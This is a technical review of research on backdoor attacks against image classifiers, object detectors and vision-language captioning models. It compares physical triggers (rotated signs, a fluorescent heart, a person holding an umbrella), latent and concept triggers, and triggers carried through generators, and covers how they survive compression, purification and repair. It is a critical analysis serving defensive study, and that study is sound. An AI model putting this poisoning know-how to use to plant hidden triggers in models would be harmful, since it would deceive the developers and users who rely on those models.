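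Wu and colleagues then degraded the photographs. JPEG compression down to quality 10 and strong noise each reduced the attack's success by at most about 10%. Blur reduced it by about 30%, mostly at mild settings, and the ASR levelled off with stronger blur. The shape of a stop sign may explain this. A regular octagon looks the same after a turn of 45° or 90°, so only the word in the middle shows the rotation. Blur makes the letters unreadable but leaves a pale band whose direction is still visible. This would also fit their observation that larger angles withstand blur better, because a band tilted by 15° is easier to confuse with a level one.

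Randomly rotating the training images by up to 45° weakened rotation triggers, whereas random shrinking had strengthened a corner patch. On traffic signs, it cut the ASR of triggers up to 45° to below 1%, because ordinary signs then appeared at those angles with correct labels. It didn't always remove the weakness, as a network with a 30° trigger responded instead to signs turned by 65° to 80°, with an ASR of up to about 60%.

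#### A painted mark at different distances

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small heart drawn on a sign in fluorescent ink, which shows up red under ultraviolet light. The models included two object detectors, which find the sign in a whole street scene, and two vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture. On 104 photographs taken from five metres, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 94.2% and 100% for every model, dataset and attack goal, a difference of only six photographs.

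The training images contained hearts photographed in various conditions, along with intermediate versions generated by software. The trigger therefore varied in training much as it would on the road, so the earlier experiments would predict success under moderate changes. In fog and rain the ASR stayed between 87.5% and 93.3%. As the surrounding light rose from 1,000 to 3,000 lux, the ASR fell from 100% to 88.5% on one detector and from 96.2% to 83.7% on one of the vision-language models, because bright light makes the glow harder to see. The same detector scored 95.2% in sunny weather, which is hard to reconcile with this drop because direct sunlight is usually well above 3,000 lux. The sign may have been in shade.

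The attack became much less reliable beyond 20 metres because the heart used as the trigger covered too few pixels. As a rough calculation, suppose a phone photograph covers an angle of 68° and the software reduces it to 640 pixels across. A 60-centimetre sign is then 57 pixels wide at five metres and 14 at 20 metres, while a heart one sixth as wide shrinks from nine or ten pixels to just over two. The sign is also hard to recognise at that distance, which is how Yuan and colleagues explain the decline. They argue that the decline matters little in practice because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to read it.

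The reported attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 96.2% or higher under JPEG compression, but the training images were also compressed, so the test shows only that models can learn the heart trigger from compressed images.

### Objects in whole scenes

An object detector usually shrinks the whole frame to a fixed size without first cropping around the trigger, so the trigger's distance and position have their full effect. The digital tests on a detector showed that a patch works poorly away from its trained position. Liu and colleagues found a similar drop on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with an attack meant to make objects disappear. The ASR fell from 96.7% in the trained position to an average of 16.2% across the image. The average is the more useful guide to a camera test because nobody can make a real object land on chosen pixels.

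*DETOUR* addresses this problem by training on photographs of a mug taken from several sides and pasted in at many sizes and positions. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) had already fitted the trigger's size to the attacked object for the same reason. Even so, *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing detector attacks for lacking physical validation.

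Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, used a relation between two objects as the trigger. They selected 1,779 training photographs in which a person held an umbrella overhead, about 1.5% of the training set, and changed only the labels. The backdoored detectors labelled such a person as a stop sign or, in another version, failed to detect the person. When the camera moves away, the person and the umbrella shrink together and keep their arrangement, so this trigger is likely to tolerate distance.

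They tested it on nine videos with about 17,100 frames. Six of the videos varied the lighting from indoor light to strong sun, the viewing angle through a full circle, and the distance from 1 to 17 metres. Average ASRs on two detectors were between 98.8% and 99.7%, and the lowest ASR for any one of these six videos was 95.7%. The umbrella moved in the other three videos, one of which introduced a different umbrella. The lowest ASR for these three was 91.9%.

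These rates are very high, but they come from less than five minutes of video (17,100 frames at 60 frames per second), in which neighbouring frames are almost identical. The three videos with a moving umbrella featured two people and two umbrellas.

A missed object doesn't prove that a disappearance attack worked, because detectors without a backdoor also miss objects. In Wu and colleagues' digital tests, a detector without a backdoor missed 49.1% of bottles turned by 30° and 79.7% of those turned by 90°. Ordinary misses probably explain little of the umbrella result, though, because the version of the attack that makes the detector output "stop sign" did about as well, and a detector without a backdoor would hardly ever make that mistake.

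The umbrella backdoor was also fairly specific, activating in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average when the person and umbrella were not in the required arrangement. The worst case was 11%, in a video where the arrangement was often close to the limit. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack's failures clustered near the same limit. The trigger tolerates changes in light and distance well, but a small movement of the umbrella can switch it on or off.

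Researchers disagree about how well clothing works as a trigger. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloaking*, filmed 19 videos of natural-object triggers that hide people from detectors, and call the attack "exceptionally robust" to distance, angle, lighting and the movement of fabric. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as an example of triggers that work unreliably when light or viewpoint changes, and put its range at ten metres. Each group was promoting its own attack. Filming both triggers under the same conditions would help settle the disagreement.

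### Comparing the domains

The table brings together the main camera results. The ranges cover different models and conditions, so they are not margins of error.

| Domain | Usual processing | Trigger | Camera test | Success (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Crop to the face, resize | Six worn objects, without earrings | Photographs of ten people | 81–100 | Wenger and colleagues |
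| Traffic signs | Crop to the sign, resize | Rotation by 45° | 30 photographs of one sign | 94.4 | Wu and colleagues |
| Traffic signs | Crop to the sign, resize | Rotation by 15° | 30 photographs of one sign | 52.2 | Wu and colleagues |
| Traffic signs in street scenes | Resize the whole frame | Fluorescent heart | 104 photographs from 5 metres | 94.2–100 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Object detection | Resize the whole frame | Person under an umbrella | Nine videos | 91.9–100 | Zhao and colleagues |
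| Everyday objects, with CLIP | Resize to a fixed square | Printed BadNets patch | Photographs from two phones | 17.9 | Liang and colleagues |
| Everyday objects, with CLIP | Resize to a fixed square | Printed BadCLIP++ pattern | Photographs from two phones | 65.0 | Liang and colleagues |

The high rates come from triggers that are large, varied during training, or both. The printed patches, by contrast, covered a small part of the scene and appeared in training only as clean digital stamps. The benchmark tests showed the same division, although no camera study changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

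The choice of triggers also favours high scores, because researchers who plan a camera test choose objects that a camera can see. The table has no faint patterns like FTrojan's, and the codec results give little reason to expect them to survive a photograph.

The researchers had backdoored all of these models themselves. Yuan and colleagues point out that they tested a recognition component, not a complete vehicle. A car's software might combine many frames, a map and other sensors before it acts, so a success rate per photograph does not measure how often the car would make the wrong decision.

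### Medical scans and satellite images

The rates in the table do not apply to medical scans or satellite images, because software processes them differently, but the theory gives some predictions for these images.

A CT scanner records density on a scale that runs from about −1,000 for air to well over 1,000 for bone. Before a person or a network looks at the scan, software usually selects part of this range, called a window, and spreads it over the 256 grey levels. For a window of width W centred on L, a density v becomes

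255 × (v − L + W/2) / W

and values outside the window become plain black or white. Suppose a trigger adds 10 units to the raw scan. In a soft-tissue window 400 units wide, it changes the picture by about 6 grey levels. In a brain window 80 units wide it changes it by 32 levels, and in a bone window 2,000 units wide by barely more than one. In the lungs, where densities are around −800, the soft-tissue window turns everything black and the trigger disappears.

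The window setting, which has nothing to do with security, can therefore strengthen, weaken or erase the same trigger. It does not affect a trigger added after windowing. Researchers who test triggers on medical images should report the stage at which they added the trigger.

Resizing should also matter. CT slices are commonly 512 pixels wide, so they must shrink by more than half to fit a network that takes 224-pixel images. With antialiasing, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel would almost vanish, while a marker 20 pixels wide would shrink to about nine. JPEG may disrupt triggers less than it does in web photographs, since medical archives often use lossless compression.

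Satellite scenes are too large for most networks, so software cuts them into tiles. A patch stays in the corner of a tile only if the tile boundaries don't move. If a later user starts the grid ten pixels further along, the patch shifts ten pixels relative to the grid, more than enough to disable the corner triggers in the CIFAR-10 tests. An object on the ground is a more reliable trigger under such shifts because it looks the same wherever it falls within a tile. With 256-pixel tiles, a boundary would cut through a 12-pixel object only about 8% of the time.

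Such an object is more vulnerable to a change of resolution. If it spans 12 pixels at half a metre per pixel, it spans only four at 1.5 metres per pixel. Rotation worked well as a trigger on stop signs, but it would probably work poorly in overhead images. Roads and buildings seen from above point in every direction, so the clean training images already show most objects at every angle with their correct labels.

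## Experiments with triggers made in latent space or from image content

In the camera tests, triggers worked better when they were large and varied during training. A smile or a dog naturally has both properties, so latent and semantic triggers should hold up well under resizing and compression. The results mostly support this, but few experiments compare such a trigger with a pixel trigger of similar size and variety.

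### From a latent code to a picture

An image generator is a function G that turns a code w into a picture G(w). Han and colleagues used StyleGAN, a face generator whose code has 512 numbers. The network starts with a 4×4 grid of features, doubles the grid's width several times, and uses the code at every stage. Changing the code at an early stage affects a large area, such as the jaw or the mouth, while changing it at a late stage affects details such as skin and hair.

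For a small shift t in the code, the picture changes by roughly

G(w + t) − G(w) ≈ J(w) t

where J(w) lists how strongly each pixel value responds to each number in the code. A 300×300 colour picture has 270,000 values, but t has only 512 numbers, so small shifts can reach at most 512 independent directions of change out of 270,000. Brightening one corner pixel and leaving everything else alone is very unlikely to be among them, because StyleGAN learned from photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to change together. J also depends on w, so the same shift changes different pixels on different faces.

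This explains why latent changes tend to be broad, but they can also affect fine detail. For example, a generator that can draw both smooth and rough skin can have a latent direction that changes one into the other.

The word "latent" also covers spaces with very different structures. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and rebuild a picture, reduces a 256×256 picture to a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each position, so 4,096 numbers replace 196,608. Each position mainly describes an area of about 8×8 pixels, so the grid is more like a small, coarse picture than a list of facial attributes. Stable Diffusion also turns the user's text prompt into vectors, and changing them can affect the whole scene. Han and colleagues shifted the text vectors in their Stable Diffusion experiments, while Xiang and colleagues changed the compressed picture.

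### Smiles, younger faces and rough skin

Han and colleagues attacked a detector that decides whether a face is real or computer-generated. The backdoor made it accept generated faces as real. Two of their triggers moved StyleGAN's code along known directions for facial attributes:

t = β₁ · smile + β₂ · age

A positive β₁ widens the smile and a negative β₂ makes the face younger. One trigger changed only the smile, and a second changed both smile and age. Wide smiles and faces under 20 are rare in the training data, and the combination should be rarer still. The third trigger, found by searching for the shift that best fooled a separate detector, made the skin rough.

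With 2.78% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate was 97.7% for the smile, 99.3% for the smile with a younger face, and 97.1% for rough skin. Five pixel triggers had success rates between 98.4% and 100%, so the latent triggers had no advantage on unaltered pictures. A weaker smile had a success rate of only 86.3%, probably because many ordinary generated faces also smile a little. Combining the weaker smile with a younger face raised the rate to 95.1%.

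After the images were rotated by 10 degrees, all three latent triggers still worked on more than 98% of them, compared with 62.7% for WaNet and 11% for a white square in the corner. Han and colleagues then repeated the comparison with faces from Stable Diffusion and four transformations. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Trigger | Unaltered | Rotated by 15° | JPEG | Cropped to the centre | Shrunk to 90% and enlarged again |
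|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White corner square | 100.0 | 3.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| WaNet | 97.1 | 19.2 | 83.8 | 98.1 | 45.3 |
| Smile | 96.5 | 91.8 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Smile and younger face | 96.6 | 93.1 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 96.3 |

The detector's accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 94% in every test, so the transformations did not make the images unreadable. Only the two latent triggers worked on more than 90% of images under each of the four transformations.

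The corner square, however, survived JPEG compression and shrinking perfectly, doing slightly better than the latent triggers in both tests. It failed only when cropping or rotation moved it out of the frame. The crop removed 25 pixels from each edge of a 300-pixel picture, which cut off the whole 20-pixel-wide square. The middle of the square lies 140 pixels to the right of the picture's centre and 140 below it. A 15-degree turn moves it to about 171 pixels from the centre in one of those directions, but the frame ends at 150. A square on the cheek would have stayed in the picture, as the smile did. The crop and rotation tests therefore compare a trigger at the edge with a trigger near the centre at least as much as they compare pixels with latent codes.

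The choice of pixel triggers also matters. Han and colleagues attacked the detector with five but applied image transformations to only two, the square and WaNet. One of the others, SIG, adds smooth stripes that brighten and darken the picture in six cycles from one side to the other. In a 300-pixel picture each cycle is 50 pixels wide, so according to the theory, the stripes should withstand JPEG well.

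The theory also predicted that compression would weaken a latent trigger whose only consistent effect is a fine skin texture. The rough-skin trigger would be a good test of this, but Han and colleagues only tested it under rotation. They left it out of the Stable Diffusion experiments because the search would have needed too much memory. A 10-degree rotation barely changes skin texture, so the trigger's 98.4% success rate after rotation is weak evidence of how well it would work after JPEG compression.

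#### Accidental activation and visibility

A naturally wide smile can probably activate the smile trigger by accident, but this weakness is hard to see in this task. The backdoor's target class is "real", so the detector's answer is still correct when a real person's smile activates it. The detector would make an error only when a generated face happened to have a wide smile. In a system that identifies people, the same trigger could cause an error whenever someone laughed.

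The experiment by Han and colleagues also suggests that a generator can introduce a pixel-level trigger by itself. They had to add correctly labelled fake faces without the trigger to the training set. Without them, the detector tended to accept all of the attacker's generated faces as real, with or without a smile. It may have learned to recognise the attacker's pictures by some other trait, such as fine traces left by the generator. Studies of latent triggers need this kind of control because a high success rate may otherwise not depend on the intended attribute.

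Han and colleagues also asked 22 people to point out poisoned images. The participants flagged 9% to 14% of the pictures with latent triggers, 61% of those with the corner square and all of those with a blended cartoon. They flagged 7% of the WaNet pictures and 2% of the clean ones. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/44, which suggests 44 judgements per trigger. If so, the gap between WaNet and the latent triggers is one to three judgements. The latent triggers were much harder to spot than the corner square, but not clearly harder or easier to spot than WaNet, the faintest pixel trigger.

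### What a generator does to pixel triggers

Developers who are short of photographs increasingly add generated images to their training data. This practice is a useful comparison because the generator must reproduce a pixel trigger from its training images before a classifier trained on its output can learn it.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* describes such a test. The researchers put a trigger on images of one class, trained a generator on them, and trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated and real images. All labels stayed correct. They stamped the original trigger on real test photographs. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those of a conventional attack that poisons the classifier's training images directly.

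| Trigger | Dataset | Poisoned directly | Passed on by a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG stripes | CIFAR-10 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| COMBAT | CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 75.0 |
| Narcissus | CIFAR-10 | 98.8 | 63.3 |
| SIG stripes | ImageNet-10 | 75.6 | 66.8 |
| U-COMBAT | ImageNet-10 | 74.5 | 51.6 |

COMBAT computes a different faint pattern for each picture. U-COMBAT is the researchers' own modification, which uses one shared, smoother pattern.

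SIG's stripes survived best, as expected from the frequency argument, but they were also stronger. They changed pixels by up to 40 levels, compared with up to 10 for COMBAT, so the table doesn't separate the effect of smoothness from that of strength.

The researchers attribute the losses both to the autoencoder's smoothing and to the generator's method of making pictures, which removes noise step by step and tends to treat a faint pattern as more noise. The CIFAR-10 generator worked directly on pixels and had no autoencoder, so the losses of 23 and 36 percentage points for COMBAT and Narcissus must have another source, such as the removal of noise. The ImageNet-10 generator did have an autoencoder, and both triggers tested there succeeded less often. It is unclear how much of that loss came from the autoencoder, since no experiment ran the same generator with and without one.

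Poisoning only half of the target class made the transfer much less reliable. For the stripes on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell to 76.3%, while direct poisoning at the matching rate still gave 91.4%. A generator trained on the class both with and without the trigger reproduces the trigger in only some of its images, so the classifier learns it less strongly.

#### Adapting a pixel trigger to the autoencoder

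Few attackers would train a large generator from scratch, so the researchers also adapted an already trained one, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ordinary retraining on images with the COMBAT trigger produced a success rate of 2.5%. Apart from any effect of the autoencoder, the trigger had leaked into pictures of other classes, where it no longer predicted the target label. Stopping the leak and separating triggered pictures from clean ones during training raised the rate to 26.4%. Replacing COMBAT with the smoother shared pattern then raised it to 46.5%.

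This last step matters for the comparison with latent triggers because it gained 20 percentage points while staying in pixel space. The researchers designed the new pattern to keep working after a blur, which they used as a quick stand-in for the autoencoder. Part of the gain may come from using the same pattern on every picture, which a generator can memorise more easily. The absolute rates are also somewhat inflated, because the patterns on the test images were up to 25 levels strong, compared with 10 in training.

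### Putting the trigger in the generator's own code

InvLBA, an attack by Xiang and colleagues, instead changes the compressed image inside Stable Diffusion partway through generation. It applies the same rescaling and shift to every poisoned image, and the remaining generation steps blend this change into the scene. The rough layout already exists when the change is made, so the object keeps its identity and its correct label.

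The latent trigger averaged a success rate of 71.7% across six small datasets, ranging from 39.9% on a set of 196 car models to 98.3% on a reduced version of CIFAR-10. The best pixel trigger, Narcissus, averaged 25.3% on natural images and 18.4% when the training set included generated ones, while COMBAT fell from 22.7% to 7.9%.

Xiang and colleagues added the pixel triggers to images that the generator had already finished, so those triggers never passed through the autoencoder. These figures therefore don't extend the results of *Data-Chain Backdoor* by showing that a latent trigger survives an autoencoder that destroys pixel triggers. The low rates must have other causes, including the effect described earlier, that the network needs the trigger less when the images are generated.

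The pixel triggers were also weak before any generated images were added. On the reduced CIFAR-10, which has 100 images per class, COMBAT worked on only 10.8% of natural test images, about the rate expected by chance. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, it reached 97.7% on the full dataset. Xiang and colleagues had tuned every pixel trigger to be invisible, and a faint pattern is hard to learn from so few examples. Their comparison is good evidence that a latent trigger can be easier to learn under these conditions, but they didn't test resizing or compression.

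Xiang and colleagues did test one purification method, DataElixir, which cleans poisoned datasets with a diffusion model, the same type of generator as Stable Diffusion. On reduced versions of three datasets, it lowered the latent trigger's success from 98.3% to 78.3% (CIFAR-10), from 72.4% to 51.2% (ImageNet-10) and from 97.6% to 81.5% (CelebA). The backdoor still worked, but the drops of 16 to 21 percentage points show that rebuilding a picture can damage a trigger that came from a generator. They put no pixel trigger through the same process, so the test doesn't show which kind survives it better.

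The attack also poisoned 20% of the target class's training images and needed a substitute classifier to fit the trigger. When the victim used a different architecture from the substitute, the attack's success rate ranged from 50.0% to 98.2%. The trigger was very hard to see. When 20 people were each asked to find the one poisoned image among five, they chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing.

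### Triggers that ordinary photographs already contain

Han and colleagues credit Bagdasaryan and others (2020) with exploring semantic triggers in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which used green cars and cars with a racing stripe. The attacker only has to assign the target label to training photographs that show the feature.

Simple arithmetic gives the cost in clean accuracy. Suppose a share p of the photographs, in training and in testing, show the feature and the attacker relabels all those in the training set. If the network would otherwise have been right with frequency a, clean accuracy falls by about

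p × a

With p = 10% and a = 90%, the loss is 9 percentage points. The attacker can reduce the loss by choosing a rarer feature, but then the network has fewer examples to learn it from.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, tried to avoid this trade-off. Their method, GCB, trains a generator to find a feature that some training images already have, that a network can easily recognise, and that has little to do with the class. The attacker changes only labels, as a dishonest annotator could. Xu and colleagues report that, averaged over several datasets, an older method relabelled 10% of the images, reduced clean accuracy by 8.6 points and succeeded on 50.9% of triggered images. GCB relabelled 0.5%, reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 points and succeeded on 92.1%. Both reductions are close to what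 the formula predicts.

The gain depends on choosing the feature well. When Xu and colleagues chose it by hand in one variant, relabelling the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate was 42.9%, compared with 100% for the feature that GCB found. With 0.5% relabelled, the darkness trigger's rate fell to 11.4%. The variant also used a simpler generator to add the trigger at test time, which may account for some of the difference. A semantic trigger can therefore need far more poisoned data than a pixel trigger, but GCB still reached 98.5% on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of images relabelled, though only 45.9% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

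#### How "semantic" is a colour?

Xu and colleagues then transformed CIFAR-10 test images. GCB's success rate was 100% after JPEG compression at quality 75, 98.4% after a random colour shift, and 99.9% after a random mix of changes such as shifts and rotations. Clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 77.6% after JPEG and to about 84% after the other two. Ordinary errors can't explain the high success rates, because even if every clean image misclassified after JPEG had been classified as the target class, the success rate would have been only about 22%.

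The natural feature was nearly always a colour, sometimes combined with position or contrast. For handwritten digits, which have no colour, it was stroke thickness. Jiang and colleagues' tint, a pixel trigger that also changes the overall colour, survived JPEG compression at the same quality almost as well. The result therefore supports the theory about smooth triggers at least as well as any special property of image content.

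The test images also carried a stronger trigger than the training images. The training images were ordinary photographs that showed the feature to varying degrees, while the attacker's generator redrew each test image with a pronounced version of it. Xu and colleagues call this difference the main reason for the attack's resilience, and it agrees with the earlier finding that strengthening a trigger rarely makes it less effective. But the 100% figure was measured on redrawn images, so an ordinary photograph that happens to have the right colour may activate the backdoor less reliably, both before and after compression.

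### Concepts in vision-language models

Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example of a trigger based on image content in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*. They attacked image-captioning models, using an everyday concept such as "dog" as the trigger. They used a small classifier to score how strongly each training image showed the concept, then added a chosen phrase to the captions of the top-scoring 1%. The backdoored model was meant to add the phrase whenever the concept was strong enough and describe other images normally.

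To test robustness, Shen and colleagues passed the test images through an autoencoder before captioning. The pixel triggers, which included a patch, a blended image and fine perturbations, all failed on each of three caption datasets, while the concept trigger kept working. This is because an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures learns to rebuild ordinary content, such as a dog, but may have no good way to represent an unusual pattern.

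Still, purification of this kind is a single, fairly severe transformation. The patch's failure can't be generalised to compression, since Han and colleagues' white square survived JPEG on every image. Pixel patterns can also survive an autoencoder. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, the stripes still produced a success rate of 66.8% after passing through a generator that contained one. The two autoencoder results are compatible, since they differ in the autoencoder, the pattern and the stage at which the loss occurred. Together they suggest that the outcome depends on the particular pattern and network.

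#### The cost in caption quality

The concept trigger lowered caption quality more on some models than on others. Shen and colleagues measured quality with CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches several written by people. On COCO, the clean version of LLaVA scored 137.8, the version with a *BadNets* patch 134.8 (2% lower), and the version with the concept trigger 118.0 (14% lower). However, the concept trigger worked on every triggered image, while the patch worked on only 55.5%.

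The loss was much smaller on another model, BLIP-2, where the clean version had a CIDEr score of 144.5, the concept version 139.9 and the patch version 138.8. Semantic triggers therefore don't always cause a loss as large as the one on LLaVA. Part of the LLaVA loss may come from accidental activation of the backdoor, because a stray phrase in the caption of a picture with a less prominent dog would lower the score, but CIDEr alone can't separate this effect from generally poorer captions.

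The concept trigger's success depended heavily on the training procedure. Shen and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training process as well as the data, and on LLaVA they multiplied the weight of the poisoned examples by 1,000. On Flickr8k, a smaller caption dataset, the success rate was zero without the extra weight, 33% at a weight of 10, 67% at 100 and 100% at 1,000. An attacker who could only add images to a public dataset could not raise this weight, and might need to poison more images. In a test on BLIP-2 with the concept "uniform", doubling the poisoned share from 1% to 2% raised the success rate from 16.7% to 60%.

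The success rates on Flickr8k are also quite uncertain. In Shen and colleagues' worked example, only 30 of 1,000 test images pass the concept threshold, while a pixel trigger can go on all 1,000. The rates of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% are all multiples of one third, which would fit a test on only three or six images. With six images, a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate as low as 54%. COCO has five times as many test images, so its figures deserve more weight.

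Success also varied with the concept and the source of the pictures. On BLIP-2 with Flickr8k, the concepts "ball", "snow" and "water" worked on every triggered image, "man" on 75% and "grass" on 70%. Among more abstract concepts, "yellow" reached 100% and "curved" 35.7%. When a model learned a trigger from Flickr8k and then captioned pictures from COCO, "skateboard" still worked every time, but "dog" worked on 62.5% and "man" on 45.2%. New photographs can change an object's framing, background and size at once, so a semantic trigger that still works after an autoencoder reconstructs the image may work less reliably when the scene changes.

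In a second attack by the same group, the trigger was the presence of a cat. They trained a model to stop mentioning cats without showing it any pictures whose captions named one. On COCO, the attack removed the word from 98.9% of the captions in which a clean model would have used it. Image transformations are unlikely to disable this trigger unless they make the cat unrecognisable. But anyone who submitted a picture of a cat would activate it, and the model's owner could find the fault by testing a few cat photographs.

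### Does latent space itself make a trigger robust?

Of the experiments here, Han and colleagues' transformation tests are the best evidence for the claim and the closest to a fair comparison. All the triggers had the same poisoning rate and similar success rates before the transformations, and the smile trigger remained effective under all four. But the triggers differed in more than the space in which they were defined.

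The white square covered 400 of about 90,000 pixels (0.4%) and always stayed at the edge. The smile changed a larger area near the middle and looked different on each face. The earlier experiments with the corner patch that varied during training and the uniform tint showed that variety and smoothness can make a trigger robust without a latent code. The latent code may still be useful as a convenient way to get both at once.

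In the other comparisons, even more factors changed at once. Shen and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 1% for the concept trigger but the original settings for the pixel attacks, which also had different test sets. Xiang and colleagues fitted their trigger to a substitute classifier and compared it with pixel triggers that barely worked on the same small datasets. Both groups tried only one kind of purification. Surviving one autoencoder or one diffusion model doesn't show that a trigger would survive cropping, and the results for the corner square show how much the two can differ.

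A more direct experiment would turn the latent trigger into a pixel trigger. One could compute the change that the smile makes, G(w + t) − G(w), for many generated faces and average the results. The average would be a fixed pattern around the mouth, with roughly the size, position and frequencies of the smile. One could then scale this pattern to the same strength as the smile, add it to every poisoned image, and apply the same transformations to both triggers. If the fixed pattern did as well as the smile, latent space would not be needed to explain the robustness. If it did much worse, the smile would probably be more robust because it adapts to each face.

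A complementary test would be to compress the rough-skin trigger, which is made in latent space but consists of fine detail, at several JPEG quality settings. Until someone runs such tests, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that latent edits which change large, central features survive ordinary transformations well.

### Robustness against the other properties of a trigger

Besides robustness, an attacker wants a trigger that is easy to apply. Software can stamp a pixel pattern on any image file instantly. A latent trigger is just as easy to add to a newly generated picture, but an existing photograph has no latent code. The attacker must first find a code that reproduces the photograph, and the reproduction may differ from the original. Han and colleagues say that the poisoned pictures in an earlier latent attack by Kristanto and others (2022) barely resembled their original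 class. They attribute this partly to a generator whose latent code mixed many attributes together.

A semantic trigger limits the attacker's control in a different way. An attacker can put on sunglasses, but can't easily add a dog to a live camera feed or prevent other people's dog photos from activating the backdoor by accident. In the physical tests, scarves and headbands also activated a bandana backdoor unintentionally. The table compares the three kinds of trigger on these points.

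| | Pixel trigger | Latent trigger | Semantic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | From almost none (faint texture under JPEG) to almost complete (uniform tint) | High for smile and age under four transformations; unknown for rough skin under JPEG | High in the few tests so far, but sensitive to the scene and the choice of concept |
| Control | Software can add it to any image file | Easy for generated pictures; photographs need a matching code first | The attacker must find, stage or redraw a suitable scene |
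| Visibility | From an obvious patch to an invisible pattern | Looks natural, and people rarely notice it | In plain view, but ordinary |
| Attacker access | Often training data alone; some attacks also control training | Training data and a generator, sometimes a substitute classifier | Labels alone can be enough; the concept attack also controls training |
| Accidental activation | Rare, except for tints and compression artefacts | Possible when the attribute occurs naturally | Likely, and more so for common features |

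Some attacks combine properties of semantic and latent triggers. GCB uses natural features in training and a generator at test time, so it requires little access, like a semantic trigger, and gives the attacker much of the control of a latent one. It also reduces clean accuracy very little, because the feature it selects is rare in ordinary images.

Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025), in *3S-Attack*, describe a trigger that is semantic mainly by origin. They take a picture from the target class, find the regions a classifier relies on, and record the strengths of the wave patterns that best represent those regions. To poison another picture, they shift the strengths of its wave patterns towards the recorded values and cap the change in each pixel. This produces small numerical changes that no viewer would describe as an object or an attribute. The trigger worked on 89.3% of CIFAR-10 test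 images.

Yin and colleagues report a similarity score for CIFAR-10 that implies each pixel value typically changes by about four levels. JPEG can erase a checkerboard of that strength but preserve a slow wave, as the earlier examples showed. Whether this trigger would survive compression therefore depends on which wave patterns the procedure selects.

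## Measurements inside the network and tests of defences

Any trigger, whether a white patch or a smile made in latent space, can change a classifier's answer only by changing the features that the network's layers compute. Researchers with access to the network can measure this change, and a defender can try to reverse it inside the network instead of altering the image.

### The backdoor direction

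Abad and colleagues start with images that a backdoored model classifies correctly, add the trigger to each one, and record the features of both versions at a late layer. If μ_clean and μ_trig are the average features without and with the trigger, the backdoor direction is

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Dividing the difference by its length gives a vector of length 1. This vector keeps the relative amounts by which the trigger changes each feature, but not the overall size of the change. In ResNet-18, it has 512 numbers.

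The final layer gives each class k the score w_k · φ(x) + b_k, where φ(x) is the features of image x, and w_k and b_k are learned in training. Moving the features a distance c along direction d therefore adds c (w_k · d) to the score. If w_k · d is much larger for the target class than for the others, a long enough move along d produces the attacker's label, regardless of which pixel change caused the move.

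Abad and colleagues directly shifted the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images in a model with a *BadNets* backdoor, without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the shift that the real patch produces, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. The shift in features is therefore enough to activate the backdoor without any patch.

This alone doesn't show that the direction is specific to the backdoor, because moving the features from the average cat to the average dog would presumably also produce the answer "dog". A backdoor should make the required shift shorter, and Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. For each class, they computed the shortest single shift that moves the features of all their clean images into that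 class. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the shift for the target class was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the average over classes. No other class was more than 0.55 standard deviations below the average. In a network without a backdoor, the shortest shift was 1.48 standard deviations below the average.

### Other patterns that reach the same features

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, but the late layer has only 512 features, so there are at least 2,560 independent ways to make small changes to the pixels without altering the features. Adding any of these changes to a trigger gives a different pattern with the same effect on the network.

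Abad and colleagues call a pattern an "alternative trigger" if it differs from the training trigger but leads to the same region of feature space. They had full access to the models and searched for such patterns by changing each colour value by at most 32 levels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the patterns they found worked on 92.4% to 100% of images across four attacks. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the rate for the Input-Aware attack was only 63.4%.

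They then examined models that a defender would consider repaired. They summarise the results as success rates above 90% on models where the original trigger worked no better than chance, but the detailed results vary more. The table gives attack success rates in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. BAN retrains a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean network.

| Repair | Original trigger | Alternative triggers |
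|---|---|---|
| BAN | 9–21 | 74–87 |
| NAD | 8–10 | 63–85 |

Abad and colleagues tried another kind of repair, retraining the models on alternative triggers with correct labels. New alternative triggers, limited to 8 levels, still worked on 95% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four attacks. For the fourth, Input-Aware, the rate was 10.4%.

These figures don't show how much of the alternative triggers' success is due to the backdoor. Networks without a backdoor also make mistakes when someone computes a small change specifically to mislead them, which researchers call an adversarial example, and some of the success probably comes from this general weakness. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers do nothing to clean models, but they report no search for alternative triggers on clean models, which is the comparison needed to separate the two causes. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's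 own trigger worked on only 60.3% of images and the alternative triggers on 100%, so the alternatives must exploit more than the network's response to the original warp. A rate of 80% on a repaired model does show that the model is still easy to mislead.

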